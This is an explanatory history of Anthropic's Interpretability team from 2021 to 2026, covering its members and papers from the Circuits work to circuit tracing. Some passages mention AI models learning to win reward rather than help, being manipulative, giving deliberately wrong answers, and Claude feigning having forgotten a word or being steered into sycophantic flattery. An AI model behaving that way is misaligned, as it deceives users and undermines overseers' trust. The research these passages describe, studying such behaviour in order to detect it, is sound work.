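# The Anthropic Interpretability team: its founding, its members and how it has changed, 2021 to 2026

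## From OpenAI to Anthropic: how the team began

Anthropic's Interpretability team studies how large language models work on the inside. Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Chris Olah, one of its seven co-founders, started the team's work when the company began in 2021. He had already spent about seven years, on and off, on the same question at Google and OpenAI.

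A neural network learns its program through training instead of having it written by hand. Engineers connect many simple units (neurons), and training adjusts the strengths of the connections (weights) until the network does well on its data. Anthropic explained in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model carries out billions of calculations to produce each word, and that its developers can't read the learned strategies behind them. Anthropic treats the team's research as groundwork for safety. Researchers who can explain a model's behaviour may be able to catch problems that don't show from the outside, such as stated reasoning that differs from the reasoning the model used.

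### The basic ideas

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover, from a trained network's numbers, the algorithms it has learned. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared this to reading a computer program in raw machine form. In his analogy, neurons are like variables and weights are like instructions, so a researcher who knows what the variables store can start to understand the code.

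*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron that fires when there is a car in the picture. The neuron is part of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. It is an example of a feature, a pattern of activity that stands for one recognisable concept. Neurons in earlier layers respond to wheels and to windows, and their weights excite the car neuron when wheels appear at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. A circuit is a group of connected features like these, which together compute "car".

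In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. This is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. It works because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so later layers can still distinguish them. So many features fit because a space with n dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to each other, even though only n can be exactly at right angles.

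Superposition makes a neural network harder to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that can't be considered individually.

The same vocabulary also applies to language models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another of its founders, gives an example in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers "Texas", which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

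### Olah before Anthropic

Olah has no university degree. According to 80,000 Hours, he took a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship in 2012, a grant for young people who go straight into research or business, and worked on machine learning independently until he got an internship at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. He spent four years there. In 2015 he was second author on the publication that introduced DeepDream, the software behind a wave of hallucinatory pictures full of eyes and dogs.

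Feature visualization, a close relative of DeepDream, became one of Olah's main research tools. A researcher picks a neuron, starts from a noisy image and changes it bit by bit until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire, whereas photographs that excite the neuron may also contain things that don't affect it. Olah had tried other approaches first, including a topological one, and told 80,000 Hours that many of them hadn't worked. He settled on what he called an "almost stupidly simple approach" of finding out what each neuron does, then how the neurons connect.

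During these years he also co-founded Distill, an online journal for unusually clear explanations of machine learning, often with interactive diagrams. He said in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* that its purpose was to reduce "research debt", the backlog of results that nobody has explained properly. Some of his later collaborators already worked with him there. Shan Carter and Ludwig Schubert, who both later contributed to the OpenAI work, co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018).

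At OpenAI, Olah led the interpretability group, called Clarity. Olah's slides for *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) list Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov as its other members. The slides put Carter among "our friends at other orgs", but *Zoom In*, from March 2020, gives Carter's affiliation as OpenAI. Carter may have changed organizations between the two, or one of them may be imprecise.

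### What the Circuits work found

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in Distill. It presented three claims as speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that researchers can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

The best-tested case was a family of neurons that detect curves. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence for what these neurons do. Some involved the inputs. Images optimised to excite the neurons came out as curves, and when the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector's response gradually faded while its neighbour's grew. The more convincing tests involved the weights. The group wrote a small Python program that filled in weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, based on their theory of how curve detection works, and the handmade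 detectors behaved much like the natural ones. In another test, Olah reported, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

The work was narrow in scope, though, and did not cover language. The group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons well, with the best coverage in the early layers, which deal with simple shapes. Their evidence that the same circuits form across networks was limited to curve detectors and a few other low-level features in several image networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

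The contribution statement in *Zoom In* is unusually specific about who did what, and the table below draws on it. Chelsea Voss joined as an author later, on *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which Distill published after Olah had left OpenAI. The author list of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), one of the Interpretability team's large papers, is a useful check on who ended up at Anthropic.

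| Person | Part in the Circuits work | Evidence of a move to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Began tracing mechanisms through the weights in 2018; advised the others; wrote most of *Zoom In* | Co-founder, 2021 |
| Shan Carter | Built research tools | On the March 2025 author list |
| Nick Cammarata | Traced larger and deeper circuits; characterised the curve detectors; helped frame the essay | Not on that list |
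| Gabriel Goh | Found the first recurring circuit pattern; explained several neurons | Not on that list |
| Ludwig Schubert | Analysed detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse detail; built tools | Not on that list |
| Michael Petrov | Built research tools | Not on that list |
| Chelsea Voss | Co-wrote *Curve Circuits* | Not on that list |

Olah went to Anthropic at the start, and Carter had joined by 2025. There is no sign here of the other five, though absence from one author list doesn't prove that someone never worked there. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job advertisement that was online in January 2026, the company still names the Circuits thread and *Building Blocks* among the earlier work by team members that its research builds on.

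### Why a company building large models wanted this

Olah led the OpenAI team until December 2020, then left with some colleagues to start Anthropic. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?*, a 2026 New Yorker article, that Anthropic started as a research institute and that its president, Daniela Amodei, has said none of the founders wanted to start a company. When Olah gave his 2021 interview, Anthropic had 17 people, no office, and a computing cluster that cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

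Anthropic's founders made interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction", Amodei writes, and shifted its focus from images to language. In 2021, Olah called it "a big bet" and said it was an unusual one for an AI lab. One of the jobs he described was for a data visualization specialist, who would take part in the research and build ways to explore models too big to inspect by hand.

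Olah's case for the research starts with the limits of testing. Developers can test a model only in situations they have thought of, and a model may do the right thing in all of them for the wrong reason, for instance because it has learned to get reward from people rather than to help them. Olah acknowledged that interpretability might not fully solve this. At best, researchers would understand everything in a powerful model. If they couldn't, they might still understand one aspect of it, such as whether it is being manipulative. If even that proved impossible, they might catch some problems some of the time, which would at least give developers a chance to start over.

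Olah spent a good part of his 80,000 Hours interview explaining why the work had to happen at a company that trains large models itself. His main argument was that other companies would build larger and larger models whatever Anthropic did, and that some safety research is possible only on large models because they have problems that small ones don't. Some of the largest language models of the time gave wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly, while small models had trouble producing anything coherent enough to count as a lie. He estimated that researchers who wait for other people's models work one to three years behind, with academic labs the furthest behind. Even safety researchers inside a big lab might lag by six months to a year if they don't work closely with the people doing the training.

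He also argued that if large models turn out to be inherently dangerous, the world will need something like a moratorium, and that nobody will agree to one without strong evidence from large models. And he didn't want the world to miss out on the help safe AI could give with problems like global poverty.

A safety company that trains large models may speed up the race it is worried about. Olah had "a lot of sympathy" for this concern. His answer depended on how much more effective safety research becomes with access to the largest models. If it becomes 20 times as effective, he said, that factor could outweigh the rest of the calculation. He gave the 20 as an illustration and had not measured it, though his argument depends on the size of that factor. One of his examples was the Clarity team's discovery of neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, that respond to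 Spider-Man in photographs, in drawings and as a written word. He said that work would have been impossible without access to a state-of-the-art model.

Asked in the same interview what researchers with small budgets could do, Olah said that interpretability doesn't require training huge models, since a few organisations could train them and many people could study them. The two statements are consistent if the real issue is access to the newest models, and in 2021 the surest way to get that access was to work at a lab that had them. Such a lab also had the specialised engineering that very large models need. That is a decent reason for Olah to want a lab like Anthropic, though it doesn't settle whether the world was better off with another one.

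There was also a commercial reason. Olah thought AI models were becoming capable enough to be useful, and that the obstacle to selling them would soon be that nobody could trust them or explain how they worked. A company good at solving those problems might make money from it.

The project still seemed unlikely to succeed. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, Olah said, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. The first results on language were mixed. Amodei recalls that in 2021 the researchers quickly found mechanisms for copying and matching sequences, which went into the team's first paper on transformers, the type of network behind language models. They also found that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

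### How anyone can tell who was on the team

As of late November 2026, the team's page on Anthropic's website describes the research but lists no members. A history of the team therefore has to rely on bylines, contribution statements, job advertisements and members' public statements, which are not equally reliable.

Contribution statements are the best of these sources because they tie a named person to a particular piece of work. Job advertisements are useful for showing how the team is organized. In one from January 2026, Anthropic calls Olah the team's research lead and describes a separate manager who handles execution, careers and hiring, so TIME was using a looser title when it called him "the head of Anthropic's interpretability team" in 2024. But advertisements can be out of date. This one lists the circuits papers from March 2025 as the team's "most recent work", so its description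 of the team may be older than its date suggests.

Members' own statements explain their motives, which can't be learned from bylines, but many of these statements also serve as recruiting. Olah talked at length about open jobs in the 2021 interview. Amodei wrote his history about four years after the founding, and he acknowledges that it is coloured by what he saw himself. The accounts also contain small errors. For example, the interviewer's introduction dates Distill to 2018, although Olah's tutorial on feature visualization appeared there in 2017.

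Bylines are the most plentiful evidence of who was on the team, but also the easiest to misread. The paper by Lindsey and colleagues lists 27 people, all affiliated with "Anthropic", and uses symbols to mark lead and core contributors. The symbols show who did most of the work on that paper, but not who belonged to the Interpretability team and who was helping from elsewhere in the company. Early papers need even more care, since Olah described Anthropic in 2021 as having "very blurry lines" between groups, with researchers and engineers constantly programming in pairs.

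## The first team, 2021 to 2022, and Neel Nanda's departure

Anthropic's interpretability researchers published their first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), on 22 December 2021, about a year after Chris Olah left OpenAI. It has 25 authors, probably a large part of the company at the time, but its contribution statement credits the ideas mainly to Olah, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda. The four had spent about a year talking and running experiments together, and they write that their contributions cannot be fully separated.

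### Who did what on the first paper

Olah led the project. He developed the foundational ideas, discovered induction heads (the paper's best-known finding) and wrote the first draft. In the author list, though, he has only the symbol for correspondence, while Elhage, Nanda and Olsson have the one for core research.

Elhage built most of the tools. The most important was Garcon, a software library that gives researchers access to the internal activity and weights of models of any size. Elhage also created the small models that the paper analyses. Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads, which shaped how the whole group thought about them. Olsson also worked with Elhage on an internal website where researchers could edit a text and watch the model's activity change. Nanda worked on how attention heads combine, analysed the small models with Olah, and made the draft easier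 to learn from.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads from these lists and adds to them. Elhage and colleagues call the lists the residual stream and treat them as a channel that carries information between layers. Elhage found support for this view in some neurons that appeared to erase what earlier layers had written there, much as a program frees up memory.

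Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Each head has one set of weights that determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and another that determines what it copies from them. The head determines where to attend by comparing a query, which describes the information relevant to the current token, with a key for each earlier token, which describes the information available there. The information it then moves is called the value.

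Nanda asked what happens when a head in one layer feeds a head in a later one. The first head can alter the second's queries, keys or values. He recalled coming up with the names Q-, K- and V-composition for these cases in a 2023 podcast interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Positive feedback from Olah around that time helped convince him that he could contribute to research.

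The group studied transformers with at most two layers, compared with GPT-3's 96. They also left out the layers of neurons, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They had made little progress on understanding those neurons and called this a major weakness of the work. The simplified models were simple enough for the group to explain some odd errors. For example, if a one-layer model uses a single attention head to make both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, that head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because it can't store the three-way combinations separately.

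### How an induction head works

An induction head lets a model continue a pattern that it has already seen in the same text. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The next word is probably "sat", and a transformer can get there with two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The word "sat" now carries the information that it follows "cat".
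2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head searches for a token that follows "cat". It finds "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

The same two steps then produce "on", "the" and "mat". A one-layer model can't do this, because a head compares the current token with each earlier token separately, without information about which tokens were neighbours. The earlier head solves this by changing the keys, so this is a case of K-composition.

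To test the explanation, the group fed a two-layer model a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still found the right places. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions in Redwood's own models. An exact rule of "look one token back" recovered 99% of what the first head contributed to the model's predictions. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and a slightly richer one recovered another 10%. Elhage and colleagues also corrected one diagram after finding a bug in their software, and the new version showed more interaction between heads than they had first reported.

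### Who led the 2022 papers

Olsson led the follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), published on 8 March. It states that Olsson did most of the work, with Olah as mentor. The team argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. They measured this ability by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th.

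Olah first noticed a small bump in the training curve of a two-layer model and connected it to in-context learning. Olsson then led the data collection and analysis across 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, most of the in-context learning ability appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. Elhage built models with an altered architecture in which the heads formed at a different point in training, and in-context learning improved at that point too. Nanda, Olah and Olsson wrote the automatic tests that score how much a head behaves like an induction head. Dario Amodei suggested organising the paper as a series of arguments and collected some of the data.

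In the paper's experiments on small attention-only models, removing individual heads made in-context learning worse, and the researchers rated this evidence as strong and causal. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they acknowledged that something else might explain them. The result still gave the group a reason to think that studying toy models was worthwhile. Nanda told AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that the researchers had found induction heads in every transformer they had checked with more than one layer, up to about 13 billion parameters.

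The team published two more papers in 2022, both with Elhage as first author and both about the neurons that the first paper had left out. One tested whether a new activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output, would make neurons easier to interpret. Elhage implemented and trained the models. The other returned to superposition, the overlapping of features that the OpenAI group had described. Olah suggested a toy network small enough to study exactly, and Elhage ran the basic experiments. These showed superposition in a setting where the researchers knew what the features were, which they don't in a real language model.

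Tristan Hume is the clearest new arrival. Hume appears only in the acknowledgments of the December 2021 and March 2022 papers, which thank both Anthropic staff and outsiders. Hume is second author of both later papers. For the first, Hume worked with Elhage and Amodei on measuring how many neurons people could interpret. For the second, Hume brainstormed extensively about ways to solve superposition and, by the group's account, pushed Olah on the subject. These credits date Hume's move into the research to 2022, but they don't show when Hume joined the company.

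The superposition paper has 16 authors, far fewer than the first two papers. Its contribution statement has no entries for training infrastructure or the computing cluster, presumably because the networks were tiny. Nicholas Schiefer, another Anthropic researcher, explored the geometric patterns that the features formed. Martin Wattenberg, an outside correspondent on the 2021 paper, was a co-author of this one and contributed much of the theory.

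### Tom Henighan and the model-training staff

The early researchers relied on staff whose main job was to build models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that having models to study makes all of their interpretability research possible. Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan led development of the training system, with Nicholas Joseph, Ben Mann and Tom Henighan as the core contributors. Most of Anthropic's technical staff worked on it. Henighan also ran the research cluster with Nova DasSarma, who helped when the interpretability work required unusual jobs.

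The induction heads paper depended more heavily on this arrangement. To watch the heads form, the researchers needed copies of models saved throughout training, 200 from each of twelve small models and 14 or 15 from each of six full-scale ones. They also removed individual attention heads more than 50,000 times, often on spare computing capacity. Elhage, in turn, worked on the training infrastructure for the whole company.

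All of this only partly fits Olah's argument that interpretability belongs inside a lab that trains large models. Olah discovered induction heads in a model that a small outside group could have trained. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, soon used donated computing time to find likely examples in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Access to Anthropic's models mattered most for the next step, which was checking whether findings from toy models held in large ones. Nanda later told The Inside View that private models and large amounts of computing are significantly less important for mechanistic interpretability than for some other kinds of safety research.

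Henighan moved from infrastructure to research, probably between March 2022 and the end of that year, and perhaps gradually. That March, Olsson and colleagues still credited him for work on training systems and the cluster. By the time of the superposition paper later that year, he was taking part in the theoretical discussions, and he and Olah did a short follow-up investigation into how features arrange themselves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a set of informal notes from May of that year, includes a research note by Henighan, Hume and five others on dictionary learning, a method for separating overlapping features.

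### Nanda's route in and out

Nanda nearly went into finance. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in about 2020, then spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He told The Inside View that none of them had felt like the right fit. When he got an offer to work with Olah, he worried that interpretability would be too narrow and tedious, but he later thought he had badly underrated the opportunity. These dates imply that he joined Anthropic in 2021, and by December he was one of the paper's three core research contributors.

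Nanda left in 2022. The superposition paper thanks him for feedback separately from "colleagues at Anthropic", so he had gone by the time it came out. In *Interlude*, a short blog post about his first independent results, he wrote that he had left his job "a few months ago" and had been taking time off and trying some research of his own. He gave no reason there or when he brought up the departure with The Inside View, so any motive would be a guess. He did say that he became sure he wanted to do this research long term only after he had left and had some success alone, but that doesn't explain why he left.

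The success was a study of grokking, where a small network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly learns the general rule. Nanda studied a network that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap back to zero at 113 as hours do on a clock. He found that it treated each number as a rotation around a circle and added two numbers by combining their rotations, using standard trigonometric identities. The wrapping happens automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists the finished work at the 2023 ICLR conference, with Lieberum among Nanda's four co-authors. The project mattered to Nanda because he had led it. He could no longer tell himself that the research was really someone else's and he had "just helped a bit".

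He also became one of the main teachers of his Anthropic work. He recorded a three-hour explanation of the framework paper, which was unexpectedly popular, and some viewers told him they understood the paper only after watching it. He covered the second paper with Charles Frye in *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, and noted that he no longer worked at Anthropic. His teaching probably helped the field more than it helped Anthropic. Nanda estimated in 2023 that 30 to 50 people were working on mechanistic interpretability, so one good explainer could reach a large share of the people entering it.

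Nanda stopped working independently in early 2023. When he recorded his AXRP interview, released on 4 February, he was still working alone but was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team, where he expected to be an individual researcher. A few months later the team's lead stepped down, and Nanda gradually took over. "I kind of ended up running the DeepMind team by accident," he told 80,000 Hours in July 2025. Wiblin, the interviewer, writes in his summary that Nanda had no management experience. He also refers to Nanda's "four years at Google DeepMind", which must be a slip, since Nanda had been there for about two and a half years and in the field for roughly four.

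Nanda, one of the four main researchers behind Anthropic's first interpretability paper, went on to lead a team at a competitor. In *About Me*, he describes the team's job as reverse engineering what trained networks have learned, which is very close to what he did under Olah. He has since explained a move toward more practical goals in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He still calls the framework paper the best he has been part of.

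## Growth and new researchers, 2023 to early 2025

In July 2023, Chris Olah posted a thread on Twitter to recruit people for the interpretability team. He wrote that most members had previously worked in other fields, including physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualization and software engineering. He wanted people with deep experience in science or engineering who had already tried some interpretability, for example by replicating a published result. The field was still too small for him to expect much more interpretability experience than that.

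Some of the newer members gave their own accounts alongside the thread. Joshua Batson, a mathematician who had moved into biology, had joined in March. Adam Jermyn had switched from astronomy to interpretability about a year earlier, and in 2022 had written a paper with Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research on neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Another new member, almost certainly Trenton Bricken, had paused a PhD to join full time and found it hard to imagine going back. Bricken had been at Harvard, doing work that combined neuroscience and machine learning.

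Adly Templeton was doing research with the team by October 2023, though Templeton's earlier career is harder to trace. Jack Lindsey, a neuroscientist, and Emmanuel Ameisen, a machine learning engineer, appear in the team's research from 2024.

### *Towards Monosemanticity*, October 2023

"Monosemantic" means having a single meaning. Most neurons in a language model are not monosemantic. In 2022 the team had proposed either training models without superposition or separating the overlapping features after training. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues explained why they had given up on the first approach and showed that the second worked on a small model.

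Brian Chen ran the experiments that ruled out the first approach. He produced models whose neurons typically fired one at a time, which prevents superposition, but each neuron still had several meanings. The group explained this with an example. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron, and there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that word perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and its error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the error, so it produces the neuron that fires for two kinds of text.

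For the second approach, the researchers ran a model on a large amount of text and recorded its neurons' activity. They then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to turn each recording into a longer list of numbers (the features) and to rebuild the recording from that list. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where x is the recorded activity, x̂ is the reconstruction and fᵢ is the activity of feature i, which is never negative. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The result is a short list of active features for each token. A researcher can look at the passages that make a feature fire, and at the words it makes more likely, and give it a label.

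The model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, was about the simplest one the team didn't understand. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion recordings of the neurons' activity, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. It had separate features for things like Arabic script and DNA sequences. Jermyn scored a random sample of features by hand, and the group argued that the typical feature was interpretable. But they had no satisfactory automatic measure of success, and described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent.

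Lee Sharkey and others outside Anthropic had already used sparse autoencoders on a language model, and Bricken and colleagues credited them with focusing on the method when it was only one of several that Anthropic was exploring. Nanda, who had left Anthropic by then, replicated the main result on a different one-layer model and found many interpretable features. But more than half of his features almost never fired, and most of those were nearly the same feature, which he couldn't interpret.

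The people doing the research had changed almost completely. None of the five core contributors, Bricken, Templeton, Batson, Chen and Jermyn, had been an author on the team's 2022 papers. Elhage and Olsson, who had led those papers, weren't on the new author list, although that alone doesn't show they had left.

Bricken built the first version of the sparse autoencoder and argued for using it. Templeton led the engineering that scaled the experiments up to large amounts of text, with help from Bricken and Tom Conerly. Bricken and Templeton also tuned the algorithm and its settings, and their co-authors wrote that it was hard to convey how much work this took. Batson designed measures of success with Bricken, Templeton and Olah, and studied whether separately trained models learn the same features. Batson, Olah and Jermyn drafted most of the text.

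Tristan Hume led an early version of the project, then handed it to Tom Henighan. Shan Carter, Olah's former colleague from OpenAI, managed the whole team. The leadership section credits Olah with "general research guidance".

### *Scaling Monosemanticity*, May 2024

Whether the method would work on a model that people used was mostly an engineering question. Bricken and colleagues gave the example of a single layer with 10,000 neurons. An autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the model it was meant to explain. They found some encouragement in this, because large AI companies are good at solving engineering problems. This also strengthened Olah's earlier argument for doing interpretability research inside such a company.

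Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They recorded the residual stream, the channel between layers, at the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream is smaller than a layer of neurons, so training autoencoders on it took less compute. They trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity.

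About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. Size still mattered, because rarer concepts got their own features only in larger autoencoders.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in photographs, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues also tested whether features affected behaviour by setting them to artificial levels while the model wrote. In one test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally pointed out that the saying was old, but with a feature for sycophantic praise set to five times its highest natural level, it called the user "an unmatched genius". In another test, Claude normally claimed to have forgotten a word when the user asked it to. When the researchers turned up a feature for internal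 conflict, it revealed the word and admitted that it couldn't forget it.

These experiments show that the features affect the model, but not that they are the best tool for changing it. Lindsey compared seven successful cases with a simpler method, which steers a model using the average difference between a few examples of a concept and a few counterexamples. The simpler method did about as well in two cases and failed in five. But the team had picked the seven because steering with features had already worked in them, so the comparison favored features. Templeton and colleagues left a rigorous comparison to later work. They also wrote that they hadn't shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

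Much of the contribution statement is about engineering that a dictionary of 4,096 features hardly required:

- Templeton split the autoencoder across several chips, and worked with Conerly to collect far more of the model's activity.
- Jonathan Marcus built a system to shuffle all that data, and the core of another that ran long chains of computing jobs in the right order.
- Conerly pushed for regular runs with standard settings, so that the team would notice when a change had made results worse.
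- Templeton, Marcus and Conerly made the displays of features work for millions of them.
- Templeton also organised a clean-up of the whole team's code, in which nine other people took part.

The team needed more engineers because a mistake in the data or the training code could waste a very large run, and several people depended on the same software. In a small experiment, by contrast, a researcher can write a script, look at the result and fix the script by hand.

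Lindsey had joined the team by April 2024, when his first research note for it came out, on how strongly features influence a model's behaviour. For the May paper, he built the tool for steering the model and led the steering experiments. He also worked on the calculations the team used to decide how many features to train and for how long, and helped write four of the paper's main sections.

Ameisen was at Anthropic by October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues thanked him and other staff for feedback. Many of them had also explored the new features at an internal "Feature Party". He was an author of the May 2024 paper. He and Craig Citro scaled the tools for measuring each feature's effect to millions of features, and he and Batson designed an example in which the model has to combine several facts to answer. That example led toward the next project. Bricken added support for images and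 ran the experiments in which Claude judged how interpretable the features were.

Henighan led the dictionary learning project again, Carter managed the team and Olah gave high-level guidance. The parts of the paper now had separate leads. Conerly led the part on scaling, Jermyn and Batson led two parts each, and Henighan led the part on safety.

The team had also begun to hire people who already worked in the field. Hoagy Cunningham was the first author of a sparse autoencoder paper that came out shortly before Anthropic's in 2023, and Bricken and colleagues thanked him in theirs while he was still outside the company. By May 2024 he was publishing research at Anthropic. Wes Gurnee joined a little later. Templeton and colleagues had discussed his independent work on autoencoders' reconstruction errors, and by March 2025 he was one of the team's core contributors.

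### *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, March 2025

A list of features shows which concepts are active in a model, but not how the model gets from one to the next. The team published two papers about that on 27 March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a method for following the steps, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. The method works like this:

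1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Put these features in place of the neurons, which gives a "replacement model" that is easier to read.
3. Choose one prompt. Copy the original model's attention patterns for it, and add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, so that the output matches exactly.
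4. For each pair of connected features, multiply the first one's activity by the strength of its connection to the second. The results form an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others.
5. Remove the parts that hardly affected the answer. This usually cuts the number of items in the graph by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.
6. Turn groups of features up or down in the original model and check whether it reacts as the graph predicts.

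The last step is necessary because the replacement model could reach the same answer as the original in a different way. Without the corrections in step 3, it also often reaches a different answer. Ameisen and colleagues first tried the method on an 18-layer research model, using up to 10 million features. On a test that excluded tokens the original predicted easily, their best replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. For Haiku, they trained up to 30 million features.

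The Dallas and Austin example in Amodei's essay comes from this work. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between the two, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the middle step matters to the answer.

They also asked Haiku to write a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features there and added one for "green", the line ended differently. Doing the same at other points had no effect. Haiku seems to have planned the rhyme, although the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

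The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The graphs show what information moves from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of changing a feature fairly well a few layers later, but much less well in layers beyond that. They also mislabelled a number of addition features when they relied on example texts, and noticed only because arithmetic let them check every case. They suspected that features for something vaguer, such as refusing a request, would be harder to label correctly.

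The engineering work had also grown again, because a cross-layer transcoder needs much more communication between chips than a transcoder whose features each serve a single layer. To give outsiders an idea of the computing required, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

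The same eight people did the core work on both papers: Ameisen, Lindsey, Batson, Chen, Citro, Gurnee, Adam Pearce and Nicholas Turner. Ameisen is the first author of the paper on the method, and Lindsey is the lead contributor to the one on Haiku. Batson is the corresponding author of both. Olah had that role on the October 2023 paper and Henighan on the May 2024 paper.

The order of the other names may reflect a change in management. In 2023 and 2024, the people who led and managed the work were listed last. In March 2025, the last five names were Sam Zimmerman, Kelley Rivoire, Conerly, Olah and Batson, and Carter and Henighan were in the middle. Carter had probably stopped managing the team by then, and Henighan probably didn't lead this project, but the order of names is weak evidence for either.

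### Managers and research leads

Olah seems to have been both manager and research lead at first. One person who recommended the team in July 2023 called him a fantastic "mentor, manager and research lead". Three months later Carter was the manager. In Anthropic's later advertisement for a research manager, the manager runs the team and handles performance and relations with other teams. The research lead is an "individual contributor", meaning someone who mainly does research rather than managing people.

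The two roles overlap. Anthropic also expects the manager to work with the research lead on direction, planning and hiring, turn research ideas into concrete goals, and understand the technical work deeply. The arrangement made sense for a group whose projects now had several sections, shared software and months of computing to organise. It left Olah free to do research himself. He wrote the introduction and discussion of the 2024 paper, for instance, and identified a family of features for places.

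Anthropic didn't separate researchers from engineers in the same way. According to the company's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, another job advertisement that was online in January 2026, every member of the team writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results. Templeton's work fits that description, since it included both the autoencoder's algorithm and the systems that trained it.

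Anthropic calls the team "fast-growing", but none of these papers or advertisements gives a headcount. The author lists can't show how much the team grew, because the 2023 list includes people who helped with one part of the project or gave general support. The lists stayed about the same length, with 24 names in October 2023, 26 in May 2024 and 27 in March 2025, but many of the names changed. Only 10 of the 24 people on the 2023 list and 18 of the 26 on the May 2024 list appear again in March 2025.

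## New priorities and the team's place in Anthropic, mid-2025 to 2026

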